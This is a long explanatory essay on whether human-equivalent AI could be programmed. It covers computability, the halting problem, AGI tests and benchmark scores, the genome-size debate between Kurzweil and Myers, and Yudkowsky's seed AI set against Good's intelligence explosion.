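# Can human-equivalent AI be programmed? Seed AI, shortcuts from biology, and the claim that the first system need not match humans

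## The argument and the background it needs

Human-equivalent AI is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. The ambition to build one is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the mathematician whose 1936 paper founded the theory of computation, was speculating about "machine intelligence" in the early 1940s. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues named the field when they proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes the conjecture behind their proposal, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

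Human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know, and nobody understands how it works. The usual objection to programming human-equivalent AI is that somebody has to write a program's instructions, and nobody can write them for a mind without that understanding. The popular form of the objection is about difficulty. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* described the brain's "wetware" as far too complex for anyone to replicate in a computer soon. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) summarizes one of their arguments as the claim that we cannot build an AI that uses language because we do not understand how we use it ourselves.

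People can sometimes build a thing before anyone fully understands it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an engine can get out of heat. This may or may not be true of minds, but around 1998 two writers argued, on quite different grounds, that people could build an AI without fully understanding how minds work.

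In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power the brain has and proposed that programmers get their software by copying the brain's learning rules and the rough structure it has at birth. Between 1998 and 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of web pages and papers about seed AI, meaning an AI that may start below human level but understands its own design well enough to keep improving it. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he wanted a system "initially dumber than human" that would redesign itself until it was smarter.

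### The reply in four premises

Neither man set his case out in numbered steps. Put together, with the shared assumptions in the open, the argument runs like this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces intelligence.
2. A program can reproduce what the brain does or, failing that, some other device that people can build can do so.
3. The builders need not invent everything, because they can borrow from the brain.
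4. The first system need not match humans, because a weaker one can improve itself.

Therefore people can build human-equivalent AI.

Anyone who thinks that intelligence needs an immaterial soul will reject premise 1, but few of AI's scientific critics do. Roger Penrose, the physicist who argues that human understanding involves something no program can do, accepts that the brain is physical and disputes premise 2.

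Rapaport distinguishes two things that "reproduce" in premise 2 might mean. One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other if it also works the same way inside, using the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. Landgrebe and Smith assume that human-level intelligence requires a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system", which makes the job look very hard. The argument above needs only simulation, and not a perfect simulation of any particular person. Because people differ, there is no generic brain to match, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

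Premises 1 and 2 are about whether a suitable program or device exists, and they leave open whether anyone could find it. Premises 3 and 4 are each meant to show, independently of the other, that someone could.

Bostrom himself described how borrowing from the brain might fail. Each mental function could depend on its own hopelessly complicated inborn wiring, so that no short list of principles would be worth copying. Yudkowsky's plan would still be possible in that case, because he expected people to design the first system themselves, with "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He wanted the system to continue the design work after that.

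If self-improvement fails instead, Bostrom's route would still be open, because in his paper AIs start to build better AIs only after they have reached human level. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, guessed that a seed AI's abilities would shoot up from a point short of human level, but he conceded that the process might stall before it got that far. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, which Yudkowsky helped to found, lists imitation of the brain and seed AI as separate paths, along with another that tries to approximate a mathematical model of perfect intelligence. So even a failure of both premises would not prove the conclusion false, though it would leave the objection unanswered.

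Premise 2 can also fail in part. If Penrose is right that no program can do what the brain does, nobody can program a human-equivalent AI, but engineers might still build one by learning to use the same physics as the brain. MIRI makes this reply to Penrose, pointing out that an AI does not have to be a classical computer. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also allows for "cultured cortical tissue", though he thought it implausible that quantum effects matter to thinking and assumed in his paper that they do not. But Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to improve by rewriting its own code, and a device whose abilities depend on living tissue or exotic physics may have no code to rewrite.

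In a mailing-list post, *Human mind Turing computable according to Eliezer*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that he had once been a "Penrosian noncomputationalist" and guessed that he changed his mind around late 2002. So for most of the years in which he was working out seed AI, he doubted that a computer could reproduce human consciousness. But his correspondent pointed out that one of his web pages from the period described human thought as something a computer could carry out. He could hold both views because a seed AI needs to solve problems, especially programming problems, whether or not it has experiences.

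### Algorithms, Turing machines and the halting problem

To see what would make premise 2 fail, we need to know what programs cannot do, and that question has exact answers.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person could follow without any insight and that leads to an answer. An example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and keep dividing each divisor by its remainder until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6, the last remainder before zero.

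Turing wanted to pin down what methods of this sort can achieve in general. He studied how people do calculations, as Rapaport recounts, and then described a machine that does them in the same way. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, as long as it needs to be. A head reads one square at a time, can write a symbol there, and can move one square left or right. A finite table of rules fixes what the head does next. Here is a complete machine for adding 1 to a number in binary notation, with the head starting on the last digit:

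- on a 1, write 0 and move left;
- on a 0 or a blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011 (eleven), a Turing machine that adds one to a binary number changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, then stops with 1100 (twelve) on its tape. For any problem a modern computer can solve, there is a Turing machine that can solve it too. Modern computers are much faster, but their memory, unlike the tape, is limited.

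A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer in every case and then stops. Testing whether a whole number is prime is computable, since a machine can try every smaller number greater than 1 as a divisor. For a thousand-digit number, this method would take longer than the sun will last, but the problem is still computable because the definition sets no limit on time or memory.

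A problem is non-computable if no Turing machine can solve it in every case, however long the machine runs. Turing found his examples through a discovery that also underlies the general-purpose computer. He showed that one "universal" machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains the other machine's rules. Programs can therefore take other programs as input and inspect them. The best-known non-computable problem, the halting problem, is to write a program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

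The proof that no program solves it is short. Suppose that one did, and call it H. Given a program and an input, H always outputs "stops" or "runs for ever", and is always right. Anyone who had H could write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

- it uses H to find out what P would do if given P's own text as input;
- if H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop;
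- if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

D can be given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, which contradicts our assumption that it is never wrong, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how H works, so a cleverer design or a bigger computer would not help.

The halting problem would count against AI only if people could solve it, or could do some other intellectual work that is provably non-computable. No single program can determine whether every program stops, though programs can determine this for a great many others. Nobody has shown that people can do better. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which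 mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

### Two claims under one name

Premise 2 might seem to follow from the Church-Turing thesis. This is the claim that a Turing machine could carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an everyday notion and not a mathematical one, but the evidence for it is strong. In the 1930s Turing, the logician Alonzo Church and others proposed very different definitions of computation, and all of them turned out to cover exactly the same problems.

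People often use the same name for a much stronger claim, that a Turing machine could simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. This physical version of the thesis is a claim about nature, and it would be false if the laws of physics allowed a process that no algorithm can predict. The original thesis would still hold, because no clerk with pencil and paper could predict that process either.

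Together with premise 1, the physical version of the thesis would imply premise 2 in its strong form. The original thesis would not, because the brain is a physical system and it is an open question whether everything it does amounts to following rules of the kind Turing had in mind. Rapaport mentions a broader notion of computation, proposed by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, under which the brain does compute, though not necessarily as a Turing machine does.

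Still, premise 2 needs only part of the physical thesis. A non-computable process inside a distant star would not be an obstacle to AI. To be an obstacle, the process would have to occur in brains and affect what people can do. Randomness alone would not be enough, since an engineer can connect a computer to a source of random numbers.

### Could anything rule AI out in principle?

Rapaport regards AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes perception, language, learning and reasoning. Computability is a question of logic and mathematics, so he thinks only a logical or mathematical argument, comparable to the proof about the halting problem, could show that some part of cognition is not computable. People have offered such arguments, but none is as generally accepted as the halting proof. Rapaport concludes that there is at present no known logical or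 mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed, though he does not say that it will.

Rapaport applies this standard in his reply to Landgrebe and Smith. They argue that the brain is a complex system, and that complex systems are beyond the reach of "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport objects that this covers only "known" models. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no other type could exist, and they do not. He adds that the experts they cite on complex systems call such systems algorithmic. He also asks why the model has to be perfect. Human drivers are not perfect, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than they do.

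These are good replies to a claim of impossibility, but Rapaport's standard should be amended to say that a successful case against AI would have to be partly empirical. Mathematics can show that a problem is non-computable, but only evidence about people can show that they can solve it. Rapaport's conclusion is also deliberately modest. Something can be impossible even if no one has proved it, and he grants that Landgrebe and Smith may have shown human-level AI to be practically impossible with present mathematical techniques. He sets physical limits aside and does not claim that the programs would be easy to write.

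A program that is possible in principle may be impossible to run in practice. Chess is a finite game, so a short program could play it perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. But Claude Shannon, another of the four behind the Dartmouth proposal, estimated in 1950 that there are some 10^120 possible games, too many for any computer ever to search. If the only program equal to a human mind were as impractical as this one, premise 2 would be true but of no practical use.

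In his paper, Bostrom tried to show that the mind is not like that, at least as far as hardware goes. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second, based on about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and signals of some 5 bits crossing each synapse 100 times a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure a thousand times lower by estimating the computing needed to do the work of the retina and scaling up. From these numbers Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both predictions were about right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, and supercomputers passed the higher one in the late 2010s.

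On software, he made a "wild guess" that neuroscience would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012. When he added a postscript in 2005, computers had matched the brain's processing power by Moravec's estimate, but he saw no sign of a dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. Brain-scale computing power had not been enough to produce a mind, so the argument still needed premise 3 or premise 4 to explain how the program would be obtained.

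## What "human-equivalent" and "programmed" mean

If someone claimed to have programmed a human-equivalent AI, we would need a test of human equivalence to check the claim, and the proposed tests differ enormously in difficulty. We would also want to know what "programmed" means, because the programmers might have written nearly all of the system or hardly any of it.

### Three tests of human equivalence

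Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, complain that people often define human intelligence as whatever most humans have. Defining general intelligence as the ability to compute every computable function, given enough time and memory, is no better, because a laptop would then count as generally intelligent.

Turing (1950) proposed a game instead of a definition. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

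The game is a poor test of human equivalence. A machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly would fail unless it pretended to be slow, while a machine that could keep up five minutes of good conversation might pass and still be unable to keep a company's accounts for a year. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that Turing ever meant the game as a criterion of intelligence. They also think that people who talk of "human-like" AI confuse intelligence with the rest of human psychology, including motives and the capacity to suffer. Nobody knows how much of that psychology a general intelligence needs, but a machine that did all of people's intellectual work would be human-equivalent whether or not it had human motives or could suffer.

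A more direct approach is to give machines the kind of tests that psychologists give people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of statistical work on which test results rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. These are the scores they gave to two of OpenAI's models:

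| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, and zero for storing long-term memories. The memory tasks include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation and summarizing the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

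A perfect score is harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. Most people could not answer the sample question about the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent means mastery of everything tested, not a college degree. A system could therefore match a typical person and still score well below 100 percent. But the zero for memory is still below human level, since nearly everyone can remember what happened yesterday.

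*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for drawing on established tests and specifying exactly whom the machine has to match. But it finds that the definition doesn't specify whether answering when prompted is enough. The definition also leaves out the ability to act independently. A system might therefore pass every test when someone gives it the questions and still be unable to run a long project without a person.

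The hardest of the three tests comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of forecasts that counted a system as AGI only if it was better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No living person would pass, since a lawyer who outperforms nine lawyers in ten is not also in the top tenth of actuaries, translators and software engineers. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent and, assuming it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, expected it in 2047. A system that merely matched a typical person would fall far short of this standard, although people often quote dates like these as forecasts of "human-level AI".

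### Why an exact match is unlikely

Yudkowsky pointed out in 1998 that an AI with every human ability would not be equivalent to a human, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. As an example, he imagined combining the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him the year before by examining enormous numbers of positions. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, "blink out" for a fraction of a second while the machine part went through a million moves, and come back with the answer. With closer integration, he would not notice the search. He would look at a position and see the dozen most plausible futures five moves ahead.

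Even without any such combination, speed makes a large difference. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the pace of Moore's law, so that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. He calculated that it could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall added that a faster mind cannot necessarily learn things that a slower one never could. Even so, an employer would see that it did far more work than one member of staff, and would not regard the two as equivalent.

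Yudkowsky also described a weaker kind of equivalence, in which a system has only some human abilities and makes up the difference with its advantages as a machine. Whether this should count as equivalence depends on whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses. For a single job they often can, as when a computer plays good chess by brute search, with little of a grandmaster's judgment. For the full range of intellectual work they cannot in general, because a system has to be good enough at everything the work requires, and a high average does not guarantee this. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about their own scores. A system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

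### The uneven profile of the models of 2026

AI systems have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but unevenly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. A typical person would probably not understand any of the problems in Tier 4, its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems.

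The same model looks much less superhuman on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover by experimenting. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for Astra because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the task, keeps track of what has happened and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the fair way to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model can see.

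Astra is as good as people at these puzzles in its maker's harness, but not in the common harness. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of arrangements like the maker's harness. They describe "capability contortions", in which one ability covers for the lack of another. Their main example is a model that manages without long-term memory because its users give it a huge amount of text every time. They say this is expensive and fails when a task takes days or weeks. But Dietrich and colleagues note that people rarely think unaided either. They use paper, phones and one another.

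If the question is whether a system can do the work, it seems fair to count the harness as part of the system, as long as the same harness works for all kinds of tasks. If engineers have to build a new one for each kind of task, some of the intelligence comes from them. We can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 scores which is true of Astra, because they cover only one kind of task.

Computer use is another weak spot in the 2025 scores. GPT-5 scored zero on handling a mouse pointer, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested with tasks such as drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. They also thought that poor visual reasoning was holding models back in complicated software. These results are a year old, and AI models can improve quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months, so we shouldn't assume that any particular weakness is permanent.

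The unevenness matters for premise 4, the claim that the first system can start below human level. A system described as below human level could still exceed it at some tasks. For example, it could be very bad at drawing circles and forget every conversation, but still program better than the people who built it.

### Three ways to program something

The most literal way to program a mind is to write down what it knows and how it should reason. This "symbolic" approach dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*). Its best-known example is Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write out human common sense. Somebody has to tell such a system that glass bottles break when they land on concrete and that people usually don't want them to break.

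Another way is to write a program that learns. An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modeled on neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. If every unit connects to every other, a network of N units has about N² weights, so a thousand units need about a million. The programmer writes a rule for adjusting the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and then supplies examples, such as pictures labeled "giraffe". This process, rather than the programmer, sets the weights, which store whatever the network learns about giraffes.

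Programmers can also leave the design of the program to an evolutionary search. They write a procedure that makes random changes to a population of programs, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats. This approach requires the least understanding, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Hall wrote that genetic programming, the main version of the method, had reached a limit on how complex a program it could find. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is very optimistic about AI, expected a simple evolutionary search to get stuck. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he rejected both this and a "huge CYC-like expert system", and proposed building AI from what scientists learn by reverse-engineering the brain region by region.

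The objection that nobody knows how to program a mind is strongest against writing every part of the mind by hand. Someone who programs a system that learns has to understand learning, or at least have a learning rule that works, but does not have to understand everything the system will learn.

### Sixty workers or one child

In 1950, Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". By his figures, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained twice that. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day of the year, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50).

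Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. An adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and only the state at birth would have to be programmed. Turing hoped this program would be short, comparing a child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

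Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would try to teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the genes and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought it would be much faster than real evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

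Turing tried this himself. He taught one child machine "a few things" with rewards and punishments, though he did not consider the experiment much of a success. He argued that if a teacher can only reward or punish, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. His example was a child who has to learn a poem by guessing the words, with a blow for each wrong guess, and who would be very sore by the end. He concluded that the teacher needs another channel as well, such as a language. Today's language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text, which gives them far more information per example than a reward would. Their makers then train them further with rewards.

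Turing also used the child machine to answer the complaint, dating to Ada Lovelace in the 1840s, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The programmer knows the fixed rule for learning, but the machine's behavior also depends on what it has learned, which the programmer may not understand at all.

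Hall estimated that raising a child machine would take part of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1 percent of the 3,000 person-years that Turing had estimated for direct programming. He wrote in 2007 that AI researchers had nevertheless spent most of the intervening half century on that approach, and were close to having a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

In 1999 Yudkowsky still expected to write most of the first system by hand. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that building a mind was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He suspected that earlier researchers believed in simple principles because their computers were too small for anything else. He thought a true mind would be too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he planned to spread the work among volunteers and an entire AI industry.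 After founding his institute in 2000, he added a note that a small private team might manage it, thanks to a better understanding of seed AI.

This part of the plan has not held up. The core code of a modern language model is short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a simple version written for teaching and experimentation, has about 600 lines and can train a 124-million-weight copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Those lines rely on much longer standard software libraries, and the companies' own systems need much more engineering. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 2.8 trillion digits, which Turing's sixty workers would have needed nearly 130,000 years to write.

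A few principles, a lot of hardware and a lot of text have therefore achieved much more than Yudkowsky expected, whether or not they are enough for human-equivalent AI. This also counts against Dietrich and colleagues' claim that nobody can "just happen to build" a human-level intelligence and then take it apart to find out how people work. They admit that you can make a fire without knowing chemistry, but say you do need to know that sticks burn and rocks do not. This seems right, but it is a rather low requirement. The people who trained GPT-3 knew that the method worked and that larger models did better, but they had no theory of how people understand language and could not have explained how GPT-3 did what it did.

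Learned programs have a drawback for seed AI, which was supposed to understand and improve its own design. An AI can read the 600 lines of code as easily as a person can, but the billions of weights are much harder to understand.

### Does the genome show how long the program must be?

Turing hoped that the child's mind would be simple enough to program, and Kurzweil argued from biology that it was. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four kinds, so each takes two bits, and the genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by Kurzweil's rounding. Much of it is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of this to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code, a large but not unusual size for a program.

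The compressed figure is a rough estimate. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, and in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) he gave 12 million for the brain. But even the uncompressed genome would fit on a couple of compact discs.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers argued that the genome does not contain the design of the brain. It contains a set of molecular tools and rules for when to use them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that by Kurzweil's arithmetic would need about 12 bytes of code. Nobody can tell what RHEB does from its sequence, so biologists had to find out by experiment, and its function depends on several other proteins. Myers concluded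 that the genome is only the data, and that the program is the whole process of development.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome and was only estimating how complicated the design is. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, because the later steps add information. He wrote that you cannot work out how much information it takes to make all the software that runs on an Intel chip by counting the chip's transistors.

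Kurzweil and Myers were partly arguing about different things. Myers is right that the genome is useless as source code without something to run it, and that an adult brain contains a great deal that was never in the genome. But the Intel comparison does not weaken Kurzweil's argument much. A chip gets its software from outside, as a child gets language and arithmetic. Nobody needs to program what the machine can learn, so the question is how much information it takes to specify a system that can learn it.

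For that question we can write down a bound. Suppose that a computer can simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, as premise 2 implies if the brain's own chemistry is what makes people intelligent. Then one way to program a newborn's brain is to simulate its development from the egg. Let L be the length of the shortest program that produces such a brain. Then

L ≤ G + E + S

where G is the information in the genome, E is whatever else the egg and the womb contribute, and S is the length of the program that simulates the chemistry. Chance events in development do not add to the total, because the program can draw random numbers and any healthy newborn will do.

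G is at most 6 billion bits. E is probably not large in comparison, since *Constructive connectomics*, a study of how nerve fibers find their targets, describes the information for wiring the brain as largely limited by what the fertilized egg can hold. The main uncertainty is S, which Kurzweil left out. The laws of physics are short, so a program that simulated every atom might be short too, but no computer could run it. A program that ran in a reasonable time would need shortcuts for thousands of proteins like RHEB, and might be very long. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to fully describe an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold could by then predict proteins' shapes very well.

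So the figure of 25 million bytes better supports a weaker claim, that a learner does not need a separate instruction for each connection in its brain. It is not a proven limit on any program that people could actually use. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares humans with a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and a full table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, which would fit easily in its genome of some 200 million bits. A list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, 100,000 to a million times what the human genome can hold.

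The genome must therefore give rules for wiring, such as "connect to your nearest neighbors", and leave the details to development, chance and experience. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's working structure must differ from person to person. Myers likewise calls each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons "as unique as a snowflake". He meant this as an objection to Kurzweil, but it helps the case for a short program, because if every healthy brain is wired differently, no particular wiring is necessary. Myers and Kurzweil might both accept the description in Mitchell and Cheney's *The Genomic Code* (2024), which compares the genome to a compressed model of the organism, decoded by the processes of development.

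Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether simple wiring rules can produce a useful network. They trained an ordinary network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. Then they trained a much smaller "genomic" network, with about 2,000 weights, to produce the weights of the large one. Every unit in the large network had a label, and the small network took the labels of two units and gave the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on the digits and training the small one to reproduce it. With the weights the small network produced, the large one got 94 percent of the digits right without any training of its own. When they compressed the network about a thousandfold, it still got 79 percent right.

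This is far less compression than in a human brain, and the wiring was specialized. A network that started with the digit wiring learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. With a larger network and color photographs, some of the wiring did help with a different task. The experiment makes it more plausible that a short description can produce a large working network, but recognizing digits is a much narrower ability than being able to learn nearly anything.

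Biology also gives a reason to doubt Turing's blank notebook. Zador argues that most animal behavior is not learned. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents, even when raised by a mother of another species. Children learn a lot, but from far fewer labeled examples than the image-recognition networks of 2019 required. Zador attributes this to evolution having wired them to learn quickly. If he is right, much of the genome's limited space encodes built-in knowledge. An AI may not need the same knowledge, or it may be able to learn it from data instead, though it would have to read far more text than any child hears.

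Even if Kurzweil was right about the program's length, we can't infer from it how long it would take to work out which million lines to write. A file of 25 million bytes contains 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 different files of that length, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first simple nervous systems to ours.

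## Seed AI: a first system below human level

Turing expected people to teach the child machine and to redesign it if it learned badly. A seed AI would redesign itself. In a mailing-list reply titled *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture, the overall arrangement of its parts. The AI makes itself more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

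Three years later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". By this wording, a system could count as a seed AI before it had improved anything, because its builders' intentions would be enough. The 1999 definition is better for judging actual programs because it requires the ability to self-improve.

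### Good's machine starts above everyone

The idea of machines that design better machines is older than seed AI. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

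The reasoning seems to be that people will have built the first such machine, so a machine far better than people at building machines can build one better than itself. But Good compares the machine with "any man", and no single person would have built it. A machine could be better than the best engineer and still be less capable than the thousand engineers who spent ten years making it. Running many copies of the machine might close this gap, if anyone could afford to.

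A bigger problem is that Good's argument starts only once people have built a machine that outdoes everyone at everything. Good thought that they would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. The objection that nobody knows how to program a mind therefore applies fully to his machine.

A seed AI would start improving itself much earlier in the project. It would only have to find some improvements that its programmers had missed or not bothered to make. It could do this without being as good at programming as they are, let alone surpassing anyone at everything.

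### What the seed claim assumes

Three things have to be true for this to work:

- Improving the design of an AI takes only some of the abilities that people have.
- A machine can have those abilities early, because code is its native material.
- Improvements to the design raise the machine's other abilities too.

If all of them hold, a machine that lacks most human abilities can begin to improve itself and, as long as the improvements continue, acquire the missing abilities.

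The idea that code is a machine's native material comes from *The Plan to Singularity*, where Yudkowsky called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". People understand a picture at a glance because they evolved to see, but they did not evolve to read programs. He compared the human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. He proposed giving the AI a sense for code, so that it would perceive the structure of a program as people perceive shapes. In 2002 he added that a computer does not get bored or lose its place, and that it can carry out billions of simple steps in a second, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times. He thought these advantages might let an AI beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive.

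Being made of code does not help a program understand code, just as having a brain made of neurons does not help a person understand neuroscience. Somebody would have to build the special sense for code, and in 2002 nobody knew how. The prediction was partly right, because language models learned to program well while they still lacked ordinary abilities such as long-term memory. But they learned from huge amounts of code that people had written, and they consist mostly of weights rather than code.

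To describe how design improvements affect a mind, Yudkowsky pictured its abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, where a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest. He compared such abilities to the central squares in chess. This is plausible for any part of the system that many abilities share. A better learning rule helps with everything the machine learns, while a better way of searching chess positions mostly helps with chess.

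GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores fit this fairly well, though people made the improvements. Seven of the ten scores rose, but long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A system can therefore improve in many abilities and still lack one, which someone then has to notice and add.

### Does designing an AI take general judgment?

The claim that AI design needs only some human abilities is the weakest of the three. Besides programming, researchers have to guess which of a hundred ideas deserve computing time, suspect when a good result comes from a mistake in the test, and work out why a system that should have learned something didn't. If this takes the same broad judgment as other difficult jobs, any system that can do it is already close to human level, and starting with a seed AI saves little work.

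A typical person can't improve an AI at all, so a seed AI must be far better than a typical person at designing AI, however bad it is at other things. The important question is how good a system can be at AI design without being good at other things too.

Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI is "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence", because self-improvement brings no benefits until there is some intelligence to work with. In a post titled *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that building general intelligence would be 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI. Making it improve itself would be 10 percent, and making it "Friendly", his term for an AI that is good for people, would be the other 10.

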